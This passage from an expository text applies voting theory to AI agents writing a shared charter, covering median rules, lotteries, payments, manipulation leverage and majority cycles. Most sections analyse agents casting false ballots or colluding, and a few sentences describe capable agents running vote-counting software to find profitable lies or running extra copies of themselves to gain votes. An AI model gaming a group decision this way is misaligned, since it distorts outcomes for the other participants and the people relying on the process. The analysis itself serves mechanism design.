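With three agents and majority voting, a voter must see both of the other ballots to be sure that a paragraph will fail. With ten agents and a 70 percent threshold, it must see four opposing ballots, and with a unanimity requirement, only one. If the repayment paragraph needs unanimous support and agent 1 learns that another agent will oppose it, agent 1 can safely vote against borrowing. Requiring unanimity for important paragraphs may therefore make false voting on related paragraphs safer. However, *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reports that a unanimity requirement resists voters who use several identities when preferences are separable.

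Designers can avoid the problem in the borrowing example by merging p and q into one paragraph. The agents then vote between both and neither, so majority rule is strategy-proof again. However, they can no longer adopt p alone, which is agent 2's favourite. Merging also works only if the resulting paragraphs don't depend on each other. If all the paragraphs in a document are connected, designers have to merge them all, and the agents can choose only between the whole new text and the old one.

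Some clauses depend on each other because they can't all be carried out together, whatever the agents prefer. Suppose three agents vote on whether maintenance gets at least half of the computing time, whether research gets at least half, and whether a tenth stays in reserve. Agent 1 supports the first two clauses, agent 2 supports maintenance and the reserve, and agent 3 supports research and the reserve. Each agent supports a feasible pair of clauses, but all three clauses pass by two votes to one, and together they require at least 110 percent of the computing time.

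The community needs a way to resolve this conflict, and that method can reward false votes. If the software drops the reserve whenever the three clauses conflict, agent 2 can save the reserve by voting against the maintenance clause, and it gains by doing so if it cares most about the reserve. In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2007) proved an impossibility theorem similar to Gibbard and Satterthwaite's for votes on logically connected propositions in general.

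### Choosing a number

A different restriction on preferences suits decisions about quantities. Suppose the charter must limit how many hours of computing time an agent may reserve at once, and the agents' ideal limits are 2, 5 and 9. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if it has one best point on the scale and, on each side of that point, likes options less the further away they are. Agent 2, whose ideal is 5, must prefer 6 to 7 and 4 to 3, but it may prefer 8 to 4 or the reverse.

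Under the median rule, each agent reports its ideal point and the rule picks the middle one, which is 5 here. Agent 3 wants a higher limit, but the median stays at 5 whether it reports 9, 20 or 1,000. It can change the result only by reporting less than 5, which lowers the limit. Similarly, agent 1 wants a lower limit but can only raise it. Agent 2 already has its favourite. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and no agent is a dictator.

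The mean is manipulable. If all three agents report sincerely, the limit is (2 + 5 + 9) / 3, or about 5.3. If agent 3 reports 20 instead, the limit is (2 + 5 + 20) / 3 = 9, its ideal. The others can also misreport. On a scale from 0 to 20, agents 1 and 2 will report 0 and agent 3 will report 20, giving a limit of about 6.7. No agent can then get a better result by changing its report, and the ballots contain very little information about the limit each agent wants.

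According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black was the first to discuss single-peaked preferences, in 1948, and to show that the median rule is strategy-proof. He also showed that the median beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the example, agents 1 and 2 prefer 5 to any higher limit, and agents 2 and 3 prefer it to any lower one, so no other limit would win a majority against 5.

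This approach could not work for the charter's original three drafts: equal shares, urgency and auction. In any order along a line, one draft is in the middle, and an agent with single-peaked preferences can't rank the middle draft last. But each of the three is some agent's last choice. Any restriction on preferences that avoids the theorem must exclude certain combinations of first and second choices. Single-peakedness does this by requiring an agent's second choice to be next to its first on the line.

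Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of strategy-proof rules. In Yoshimura's restatement, if a rule for n voters with single-peaked preferences is strategy-proof, treats voters alike and respects unanimity, then it takes the median of the n real ballots and n − 1 ballots that the designers fixed in advance.

With three agents there are two fixed ballots, and their positions determine how cautious the rule is. If one is at each end of the scale, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of the agents' ideal points. If both are at the bottom, the result is the lowest ideal point. If the current limit is 4, both fixed ballots are at 4, and the agents' ideal points are 2, 5 and 9, the five numbers are 2, 4, 4, 5 and 9, so the limit stays at 4. If agent 1's ideal point were 6 instead of 2, the numbers would be 4, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the limit would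 rise to 5. When both fixed ballots are at the current limit, the limit changes only if every agent wants to move it in the same direction, and it moves only as far as the agent who wants the smallest change would move it.

These guarantees depend on the shape of the preferences, and a numerical scale doesn't ensure that shape. Suppose agent 3 has a single job that takes 9 hours and is useless if it stops early. Under any lower limit, agent 3 can't finish and would rather the others reserved as little as possible. It ranks 9 first but prefers 2 to 5. If it reports 2 instead of 9, the median falls from 5 to 2, and agent 3 gains. Fixed costs, minimum sizes and deadlines can all produce preferences like this.

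A voter may also fail to notice that honesty is best. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) uses a stricter standard, under which the worst result an agent could get by being honest must be at least as good as the best it could get by misreporting. The median rule fails this standard. If agent 1 honestly reports 2, the other two might both report 20, and the limit will be 20. If agent 1 reports 3 instead, the others might both report 2, and the limit will be 2, agent 1's ideal. Comparing these extremes doesn't show that honesty is best, so the agent has to compare its options for each combination of reports the others might make.

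Bade and Gonczarowski consider the rules that pick the lowest ideal point, the second lowest and so on, and show that only those that pick the lowest or the highest can meet this standard. To find the lowest, the software can raise the limit one hour at a time until an agent stops it. An agent that waits for its ideal point never ends up with a limit it likes less than any it passed up. A community that doubts its agents' reasoning might prefer this procedure, although it lets the most restrictive agent set the limit.

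### Two numbers at once

Most charters contain more than one number. Suppose the agents must decide how many hours a day an agent may reserve and for how many days. If preferences are separable, so that an agent's ideal number of hours doesn't depend on the number of days, the community can set each number to the median of the agents' ideal values. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) proves that every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must set each number separately, using only the voters' ideal values for that number.

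They then considered what happens if an agent's ideal value for one number depends slightly on the other number. Their argument is easiest to follow with two agents and a rule that lets agent 1 set the hours and agent 2 set the days. Agent 1's ideal is 8 hours a day for 2 days, and for every extra day it wants half an hour less per day. Agent 2's ideal is 2 hours a day for 6 days, and it judges any other result by its straight-line distance from that point.

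If both agents report their ideal points and the rule takes the hours from agent 1 and the days from agent 2, the charter allows 8 hours a day for 6 days. But with 6 days, agent 1 would rather have 6 hours, so it gains by reporting 6. Agent 1 would have no reason to lie if the designers asked how its ideal hours depend on the days and gave it the best number of hours for whatever agent 2 chooses.

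But agent 2 does, because its report now affects both numbers. If it honestly reports 6 days, the result is 6 hours and 6 days. The hours are 4 away from its ideal, so the squared distance is 16. If it reports 8 days, agent 1's ideal falls to 5 hours, and the result is 5 hours and 8 days. That differs from agent 2's ideal by 3 hours and 2 days, so the squared distance is 9 + 4 = 13. Agent 2 therefore gains by asking for more days than it wants.

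Border and Jordan proved that this problem is general. They studied quadratic preferences, in which a coefficient for each pair of numbers measures how much one affects the ideal value of the other. Taking separate medians is strategy-proof if these coefficients must all be zero, but if they can take any value up to some limit, however small, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is dictatorial. Nearly separable preferences are therefore not enough to rule out manipulation completely without a dictator, although the theorem doesn't measure how much an agent could gain when the dependence is slight.

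Any one agent's quadratic preferences become separable if the designers describe the options differently, for example by total hours instead of hours and days. It was unclear whether the impossibility arises because agents divide up the issues differently from one another or because the designers don't know in advance how the agents will divide them. If all agents think in terms of the same underlying quantities and the designers can identify them, voting on those quantities would work.

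Zhou's *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (1991) reached a similar conclusion under broader assumptions. Preferences need only be continuous and convex, where convex roughly means that an agent never likes a blend of two options less than both of them. Under these assumptions, any strategy-proof rule is dictatorial if the decision has more than one dimension.

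The designers can still reduce the decision to one dimension by offering only packages along a line, from 8 hours a day for 2 days to 2 hours a day for 6 days, and taking the median of the agents' favourite packages. Convex preferences have no second peak along such a line. The agents can't choose any combination off the line, and whoever draws the line decides which combinations are excluded.

Some researchers represent whole documents as points. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), for example, gives each agent an ideal document in a space that may have many dimensions. Measuring the distance between texts does not place them on a single line, so the median rule's guarantee against strategic voting doesn't apply.

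### Which parts of a document qualify

A single numeric limit, such as a notice period, a spending cap or the length of a term of office, is the best candidate for choosing by the median. Its possible values have a natural order, and most agents will probably have one ideal value and dislike large departures from it. A designer should first check for agents whose work depends on reaching some minimum, since they may prefer either extreme to the middle.

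Shares of a budget look similar but are less suitable because they have to add up to 100 percent. Suppose three agents propose dividing the time between maintenance, research and training as 50–30–20, 20–50–30 and 30–20–50. The median for each item is 30, which leaves 10 percent unassigned. Any method of distributing the remainder makes each share depend on the votes about the others, so an agent may be able to raise one share by misreporting its ideal for another. Dividing the time between three items means choosing two independent numbers, so Zhou's result applies if agents may hold any continuous and convex preferences over the divisions.

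Separate votes suit items that have little to do with each other, such as which holidays to observe or which outside databases to subscribe to. Even then, a shared budget can connect the items, since an agent may want either of two databases but not both.

Constitutional clauses are mostly unsuited to voting paragraph by paragraph. Definitions change the meaning of the clauses that use them, exceptions matter only if the rule they modify is adopted, and an agent may accept a strong power only with a check on it. In the constitutions that agents wrote for Niranjani and colleagues, each rule also has a priority level. How much that level matters depends on which other rules exist and where they rank, so an agent can hardly judge a rule's level separately from the other rules.

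A community could use the median to set stand-alone numbers in its document, vote separately on independent items, and merge each small group of connected clauses into one paragraph. The theorem still applies to any remaining text that meets its premises. The ballots won't show whether the designers have sorted the text correctly, because under these rules an agent reports only its favourite, not how it ranks the alternatives.

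### Rules that return several winning drafts

All of these rules produce exactly one text. A community might instead use a rule that can select several winning drafts, and let an editor choose among them. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to such rules.

Their theorem assumes that there are three or more drafts, that voters may submit any strict rankings, and that the rule always returns at least one draft. It states that these four conditions can't all hold: (1) every draft is among the winners at some profile; (2) no voter's favourite is always the sole winner; (3) no voter can manipulate the rule; and (4) a single draft wins whenever all voters but one submit the same ranking and the last submits either that ranking or the same one with its top two drafts swapped. The version that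 Endriss presents drops condition 4 but strengthens conditions 1 and 2.

A voter who changes the set of winners may not know which of them the editor will choose, so the definition of manipulation has to allow for uncertainty. Duggan and Schwartz count a false ballot as a manipulation if, whatever odds the voter gives to each tied draft, some strength of preference consistent with its ranking would make the change worthwhile. In practice, this means the false ballot would benefit either an optimist, who expects the editor to choose the voter's favorite of the tied drafts, or a pessimist, who expects the editor to choose the voter's least favorite.

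One possible rule picks the draft that beats each of the others by majority, if there is one, and otherwise returns all three for an editor to choose from. The agents' true rankings, A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, form a majority cycle, so the rule returns all three. If agent 2 submits C>B>A instead, C beats both other drafts and wins alone. Agent 2 gains if it is a pessimist who expected the editor to choose A, its last choice, but loses if it is an optimist who expected B, its first. Whether it should vote falsely therefore depends on what it believes about the editor. Passing ties to an editor whose choices are hard to predict makes manipulation riskier, but it also leaves the decision to someone outside the vote.

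Without the condition about near-agreement, a rule can resist manipulation by both optimists and pessimists by returning every draft that any agent ranks first. An optimist has nothing to gain because its favourite is always included. A pessimist can't remove the drafts that other agents rank first, and including its own favourite never makes the worst draft in the set worse. But this rule ignores how many agents rank each draft first. If 99 agents rank A first and one ranks B first, both drafts win.

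A narrower definition of manipulation allows more useful rules. Lederer (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, reports a result obtained with Felix Brandt about the top cycle, the smallest set of drafts in which each one beats every draft outside the set by majority. For three agents and three drafts, this is the same rule that agent 2 could manipulate above. The top cycle satisfies a mild form of strategy-proofness that doesn't count a gamble like agent 2's as manipulation. With the charter's original rankings, it still returns all three drafts, and the editor has to choose among them.

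## Lotteries, payments and manipulation that is hard to find

When a rule returns several winning drafts, a lottery could choose among them instead of the editor. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance. A community could also charge agents for their influence, or use a rule that makes profitable false ballots hard to find. If it rejects all of these options, it can still choose a rule under which a false ballot achieves less.

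### Drawing one ballot

Under random dictatorship, each agent names its favourite draft, the software draws one agent at random, and that agent's draft becomes the charter. Gibbard described the method in his 1973 article and objected that it "leaves too much to chance".

With the charter's original rankings, A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, each draft wins with probability 1/3. Suppose agent 2 names C instead of its favourite, B. If the software draws another agent, agent 2's ballot has no effect. If it draws agent 2, C becomes the charter, which agent 2 likes less than B. Agent 2 can therefore only lose by misreporting, and it can work this out without knowing anything about the other agents.

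A ranking isn't always enough to compare two lotteries. An agent with the ranking B>C>A may or may not prefer C for certain to a coin toss between B and A. So a rule that uses chance is called strategy-proof if no false ballot can raise an agent's expected utility, whatever utilities produce its ranking.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem describes all such rules for three or more options. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) presents each one as a lottery over "unilateral" rules, whose outcome depends on a single voter's ballot, and "duple" rules, under which only two options can win. For example, the software could draw two of the three drafts at random and hold a majority vote between them. No agent decides the result alone, but even if all three agents rank A first, A has a one-in-three chance of being left out of the pair.

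If a draft that everyone ranks first must always win, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof method, though some agents may have a better chance of being drawn than others. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) gives a similar corollary for rules that never pick a draft when every voter prefers the same other draft. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) extends the result to rules that draw a set of winning drafts, and finds that such a rule must always draw a single draft that some voter ranks first.

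Random dictatorship can't choose a compromise. Suppose the agents add a draft D, which all three rank second. Each agent values its favourite at 10, D at 9 and the other two drafts at 0. All three would rather have D than the lottery, which is worth 10/3 on average to each of them, but D can't win because nobody ranks it first.

The method is also risky for a constitution because a constitution can change how the community makes later decisions. Suppose one agent in a hundred wants a charter that abolishes the lottery and puts that agent in charge. The charter has a 1 percent chance of winning each draw. If the community draws again for every revision, the chance that the charter has won passes one half at the 69th draw, and once it wins, no later draw can undo it.

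Repeated draws also make the text unstable. If three agents have different favourites, each new draw has a 2/3 chance of replacing the charter. The community can avoid this by drawing once and locking the text, but then a single draw decides the whole charter. Random dictatorship is better suited to small, reversible decisions, such as which agent's proposal to discuss first.

### Strategy-proof training

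Researchers who study how to combine people's preferences in AI training have run into the same limits. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, labelers compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer the labelers prefer. If labelers disagree, the training works like a vote on how the model should behave. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that standard training implicitly combines the comparisons much as a Borda count would, which can give labelers a reason to misreport their preferences.

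*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent methods for learning from diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. Under one of them, a single strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The labeler pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that no labeler actually cares about, which gives it more influence over the rest of the model's behaviour.

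They also proved that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k labelers can do k times worse than the best possible policy, measured by the labelers' average benefit. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this rule either follows one labeler or always chooses between the same two answers. Suppose a method follows one of ten labelers. That labeler values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method picks X, whose average value is 0.1, although Y's is 0.999. A method that always chooses between the same two answers does badly when both are nearly worthless to everyone.

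To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem so that it resembles voting separately on several numbers. They estimate how much weight each labeler gives to each feature of an answer, then take the median for each feature, using cautious estimates to allow for error. They assume that the model can be adjusted on each feature independently. Their method is only approximately strategy-proof because the estimates are uncertain, but a labeler's possible gain from misreporting shrinks as the data grows.

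*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two answers to each query. It assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the answers' features. This excludes many preferences Gibbard's 1977 theorem allows, so more rules are strategy-proof. For example, people can vote on each query separately, much as agents with separable preferences can vote on each paragraph. Random dictatorship is a special case in which the chance of each answer equals the share of people who prefer it, weighted if some people are more likely to be drawn.

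Developers can get this result without running a lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single trained model whose answers vary from run to run can match a random dictatorship's average effect on each person, or come as close to it as the developers like. Ordinary RLHF also has this effect if labelers make no errors, each has the same influence on every query, and the queries in training resemble those in use.

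A lottery is less risky for a model than for a constitution. A model answers many queries, so someone who dislikes one answer may like the next, whereas a constitution is a single text that applies to everyone. Even for a model, the loss from random dictatorship can be unlimited if most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong one in the opposite direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In those sets, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible benefit.

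### Paying for influence

Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each agent states how much every draft is worth to it. The software adopts the draft with the highest total stated value and charges each agent for the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose the three agents value the drafts as follows, in hours of computing time.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
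| Agent 2 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Agent 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 18 | 14 |

Draft B wins. Without agent 1, the winner would be C, which is worth 14 hours to agents 2 and 3 together. B is worth 11 hours to them, so agent 1 pays 3 hours. Without agent 2, the winner would be A, which is worth 15 hours to agents 1 and 3 together. B is worth 7 hours to them, so agent 2 pays 8 hours. Without agent 3, B would still win, so agent 3 pays nothing.

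Agent 1 could make its favourite, A, win by claiming that A is worth 14 hours to it. It would then pay 9 hours, because the others get only 5 hours from A and could have had 14 from C. A is really worth 10 hours to agent 1, so it would end up with 10 − 9 = 1 hour, less than the 7 − 3 = 4 hours it gets by telling the truth.

The same reasoning holds in general. After paying, an agent is left with its own value for the winning draft, plus the others' stated values for it, minus the total the others could have had without the agent. The agent's report doesn't affect that last amount. The agent therefore does best when the software maximises the sum of the agent's true value and the others' stated values, which it does if the agent reports its value truthfully.

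The theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that agents may rank the outcomes in any order. Here each outcome includes a payment as well as a draft, and the rankings are restricted. Every agent must prefer paying less for the same draft, and an hour must be worth the same to it whichever draft wins.

The 11 hours that agents 1 and 2 pay can't simply go back to the group. Suppose the software returns a third of the payments to each agent. If agent 3 claims that C is worth 11 hours to it instead of 8, B still wins, but agent 1's payment rises from 3 to 6. Agent 3's refund rises from 11/3 hours to 14/3, so it gains an hour by lying. The community can avoid this by destroying the hours or giving them to someone outside the vote.

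Agents can also collude. If agents 1 and 3 both claim that A is worth 100 hours to them, A wins. Neither pays anything, because A would still win if either one alone were removed. Both are better off than under B, and agent 2 gets the draft it likes least.

The agents could pay in computing time, as here, or in usage credits, places in a queue, their principals' money or game tokens like those in the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues. But an agent must have some reason to save the currency. If its credits expire when the session ends, it loses nothing by spending them all, so its bids don't show how much it values each draft.

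Computing time is an awkward currency for this charter because draft C lets agents obtain hours at auction, so a spare hour may be worth more or less under C than under A. Payments also favour rich agents and agents with rich principals, which is a serious objection when the vote concerns basic rights. Researchers have adapted such payments to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid them because payments are often impractical.

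### Manipulation that is hard to compute

In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) accepted that profitable false ballots exist and proposed making them hard to find. They presented a voting rule under which software can find the winner quickly, but finding a successful manipulation is NP-complete, even for a voter that knows everyone else's preferences. Software can quickly check whether a given false ballot would succeed, but no known method quickly finds a successful one in every case. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved a similar result for instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option that the fewest voters rank first.

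Many standard rules don't offer this protection. Under the Borda count, an agent that wants draft X to win and knows the other agents' ballots can put X first and then rank the remaining drafts from the fewest points on those ballots to the most. If this doesn't make X win, no ballot the agent could cast will. The agent can repeat this test for each draft it prefers to the current winner.

Even where finding a manipulation is hard in general, it is easy when there are few drafts. With three drafts, an agent can try all six ballots. A program that checks a million ballots a second needs about four seconds for ten drafts, 15 days for 15 drafts and about 77,000 years for 20. Faster methods than trying every ballot may exist, so the last two figures don't guarantee safety.

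NP-completeness also describes only the worst case, so a rule can be hard to manipulate at a few unusual profiles and easy at most others. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, asked how often a random manipulation succeeds. They assumed that every profile is equally likely, chose one voter at random and replaced its ballot with a random one.

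The answer depends on how far the rule is from being a dictatorship or having only two possible winners. This distance, ε, is the share of profiles whose results would have to change to make the rule one or the other. For plurality rule with three agents, three drafts and alphabetical tie-breaking, C wins at 56 of the 216 profiles. Changing those results would leave only A and B as possible winners. Turning the rule into a dictatorship would take more changes, so ε is 56/216, or about 0.26.

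Friedgut and colleagues proved that, for any rule with n voters and three options, the random manipulation succeeds with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If the rule treats all options alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n. C is extremely small, so we learn little about small groups from the general bound. In the plurality example, we can count the cases directly, and a random ballot from a random agent succeeds 2 times in 81.

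For four or more options, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for rules that treat all options alike. They concluded that computational difficulty can't hide manipulations completely. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition about equal treatment. If a rule with n voters and k ≥ 3 options is at distance ε from every rule that can't be manipulated, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

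ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

For three agents and three drafts, the bound is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, whereas the true share of manipulable profiles under plurality is 36 in 216. Mossel and Rácz did not try to make the bound tight. It matters because it shrinks only polynomially as voters and options are added, so no reasonable rule can make manipulable profiles exponentially rare. In the share of profiles that the bound guarantees, a voter can gain by rearranging just four neighbouring options on its ballot, so it can find a useful false ballot without searching through every ranking.

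These results don't fully rule out a computational barrier to manipulation. It might be that only a few voters can find a misreport that benefits them. Real preference profiles also aren't all equally likely. Agents built on the same language model may rank drafts similarly, and if they all agree on a favourite, no one can gain by misreporting under plurality rule. But if they split evenly between two drafts, close votes may be more common than the theorems assume.

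More capable agents weaken the barrier further, even though the same problems remain NP-complete. Agents that can program can copy the community's vote-counting software, test thousands of ballots and write search methods for the profiles they actually face. Human voters rarely have the time or skill to do this. Current models can also do original work on the theory of manipulation. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) found the proof of the main impossibility theorem in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* through repeated exchanges with GPT-6.1 Sol.

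Hiding the other ballots probably protects better against manipulation than making the calculation difficult, because even a perfect search depends on knowing those ballots. A community that relies on this should collect ballots secretly and all at once, although agents can still learn about each other's preferences from debate and earlier votes. Experiments are needed to find out whether models actually look for manipulations.

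### How many votes a lie is worth

If a community can't prevent manipulation, it can try to limit how much an agent gains from it. Berker and colleagues measure this gain in extra copies of the agent's sincere ballot. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number of extra copies that always gives the agent a result at least as good as its best false ballot would, provided that any larger number does too. A strategy-proof rule has a leverage of zero.

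In the plurality vote on the charter, agent 2 could change the winner from A to its second choice, C, by voting falsely. If the software had counted agent 2's sincere ballot twice, agent 2's favourite, B, would have won, so one extra sincere vote is worth more to agent 2 than the lie. The same is true under the Borda count, where one extra copy of the ballot brings the totals to five points for B, four for C and three for A.

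With more voters, the rules differ greatly. The next table gives the leverage for n voters and m drafts. Maximin picks the draft whose worst head-to-head result is best. Black's rule picks the draft that beats every other draft head-to-head, and uses the Borda count if no draft does.

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | With 101 agents and 10 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | At most 8 |
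| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 50 |
| Maximin | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | 89 to 91 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |
| Black's rule | n − 1 | 100 |

To see where the 50 comes from, suppose agent 1 ranks A first, B second and C third. Of the other 100 agents, half rank B first and half rank C first, and C wins ties. If agent 1 votes for B, B wins by 51 votes to 50. If it votes sincerely, it needs 50 extra copies for A to get 51 first places and beat C.

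An agent can gain less by lying under the Borda count. Suppose there are m options and the agent prefers B to C. Its sincere ballot already gives B at least one more point than C. A false ballot can give B at most m − 1 more points than C, so lying improves B's position relative to C by at most m − 2 points. Each extra copy of the sincere ballot improves it by at least one point, so m − 2 extra copies are enough to match the false ballot's effect, however many other agents vote.

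Two rules that resist manipulation when voters don't know how ties will be broken do badly on this measure, which assumes the voter knows the tie-breaking order. The top cycle has a leverage of at least n − 2. For the rule that returns every draft some agent ranks first, no number of extra votes is enough to match what a false ballot can achieve. Extra copies of a ballot don't change which drafts this rule returns, but a false ballot can add the agent's second choice, which may then win the tie.

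Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule can improve on the Borda count if it treats voters alike, lets every draft win at some profile and keeps its leverage below a fixed limit for groups of every size. This extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows only that the leverage of such a rule can't be zero.

The Borda count does well when there are many voters and few options, but a document may have few voters and many possible drafts. Ten optional paragraphs allow 1,024 drafts. If six agents choose among them, the leverage is 1,022 under the Borda count and only 3 under plurality. A community that wants to use the Borda count should therefore shortlist drafts first, although agents may then have a reason to vote strategically when choosing the shortlist.

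The Borda count can also reject a majority's favourite. If three agents rank the drafts A>B>C and two rank them B>C>A, B wins with seven points to A's six. Avoiding this requires accepting high leverage, because with an odd number of voters n, any rule that treats voters alike and always elects a majority's favourite has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests making training harder to manipulate by replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that choose any option that beats every other head-to-head. Measured by leverage, that change would make manipulation more powerful when labelers greatly outnumber the options.

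A rule with low leverage can still give agents many opportunities to manipulate. With three agents, three drafts and alphabetical tie-breaking, some agent can manipulate the Borda count at 51 of the 216 profiles, compared with 36 under plurality. A community might therefore choose plurality if it worries about how often agents can gain by lying, or the Borda count if it worries about how much influence a lie can replace.

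The measure also helps when every agent can choose between lying and getting extra votes. Suppose each agent can cast either one false vote or k + 1 sincere ones, and all three hold the charter's original rankings. Under plurality, if everyone is sincere, A wins the three-way tie. Agent 2 can give up its extra votes to cast one false vote for C, which then beats A by k + 2 votes to k + 1. This works however large k is, because A and C each get k extra votes from the other agents. Under the Borda count, one extra vote for each sincere agent is enough to make sincere voting the best choice for all of them. AI agents may be able to get extra votes easily by running more copies of themselves, if the community counts each copy as a voter.

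## Majority cycles, approval thresholds and control of proposals

A charter can keep changing even if every agent always votes truthfully. With the original rankings, A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, each draft loses to another by two votes to one, so C replaces A, B replaces C, and A replaces B.

A majority vote between two drafts is strategy-proof, as Kirneva and Nuñez (2023) note in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*. So each vote in the cycle is strategy-proof on its own, but the community still has no stable document.

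### Charters with two numbers

If a charter sets a single number and preferences are single-peaked, the median of the voters' preferred values beats every other value in a majority vote, so the text is stable. If the charter sets two numbers, there is usually no pair of values that beats every other pair, so the text is usually not stable.

Suppose the charter sets how many hours a day an agent may reserve and for how many days. Agent 1's ideal is 2 hours for 2 days, agent 2's is 8 hours for 4 days, and agent 3's is 4 hours for 8 days. Each agent prefers charters closer to its ideal in straight-line distance. These preferences are separable, so taking the median of the agents' ideals for each number is strategy-proof. The result is 4 hours for 4 days.

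If the agents may then propose changes to both numbers at once, the charter can move as follows. The table gives squared distances, so lower values are better for the agent.

| Charter | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, 4 days | 8 | 16 | 16 | (Starting point) |
| 7 hours, 7 days | 50 | 10 | 10 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| 1 hour, 8 days | 37 | 65 | 9 | Agents 1 and 3 |
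| 5 hours, 1 day | 10 | 18 | 50 | Agents 1 and 2 |

After three sincere votes, the community has a charter that all three agents like less than the one they started with. They can vote unanimously to restore the original charter and then repeat the same three votes. If the community allowed changes to only one number at a time, the original charter would be stable, since no majority wants to move either number away from its median.

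Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a point like this is stable under majority rule only if the voters' wishes balance. In the simplest case, the charter is one voter's ideal, and the other voters form pairs that want to move it in exactly opposite directions. With three agents, one agent's ideal must therefore lie on the line between the other two. If agent 3's ideal were 5 hours for 3 days, halfway between the ideals of agents 1 and 2, that charter would be stable. If agent 3 then came to prefer 4 days to 3, no charter would be stable.

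Large groups face the same problem. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's condition to a continuous spread of voters. The charter is in equilibrium only if, for any range of directions, as many voters want to move it in those directions as in the opposite ones.

When this balance is missing, majority votes can move the charter almost anywhere. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any point to almost any other, including points that every voter likes less than the starting one. The theorem requires that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally, a condition that agents with identical preferences violate. For example, if two of the three agents had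 the same ideal, they would form a majority, and their ideal would be stable.

The theorem shows that such chains exist, but not that votes will follow them. In the table, the second change passes only because agent 3 slightly prefers 1 hour for 8 days to 7 hours for 7 days, and somebody has to find that proposal. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a charter towards the centre of the voters' ideals than away from it. They measure the difficulty by the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideals on either side. The smaller the yolk, the less influence whoever chooses the proposals has, and ordinary sequences of votes will probably end near the centre. A community's text could therefore keep changing indefinitely, but only within a small range.

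### The threshold that stops cycles

Requiring more than a bare majority can stop a cycle. Consider a cycle of m drafts, in which each draft replaces the one before it and the first replaces the last. An agent that votes sincerely can support at most m − 1 of these m replacements, because supporting them all would mean ranking each draft above the previous one, and so ranking the first draft above itself.

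With n agents, the m votes therefore collect at most n(m − 1) votes in favour. If each replacement needs q votes, the cycle needs at least mq of them. So a cycle is possible only if mq ≤ n(m − 1), or

q/n ≤ (m − 1)/m.

The limit is two-thirds for a cycle of three drafts, three-quarters for four and nine-tenths for ten. A 70 percent rule, like the one in *Emergence World*, prevents cycles of three but allows cycles of four. Suppose ten agents rank four drafts as follows.

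| Ranking | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| A>B>C>D | 3 |
| B>C>D>A | 3 |
| C>D>A>B | 2 |
| D>A>B>C | 2 |

If the charter is A and someone proposes D, D wins by seven votes to three, because only the three agents who rank A first prefer A to D. C then replaces D by eight to two, with only the two agents who rank D first voting to keep it. B replaces C by eight to two, and A replaces B by seven to three. The charter is then A again, although every change met the 70 percent requirement.

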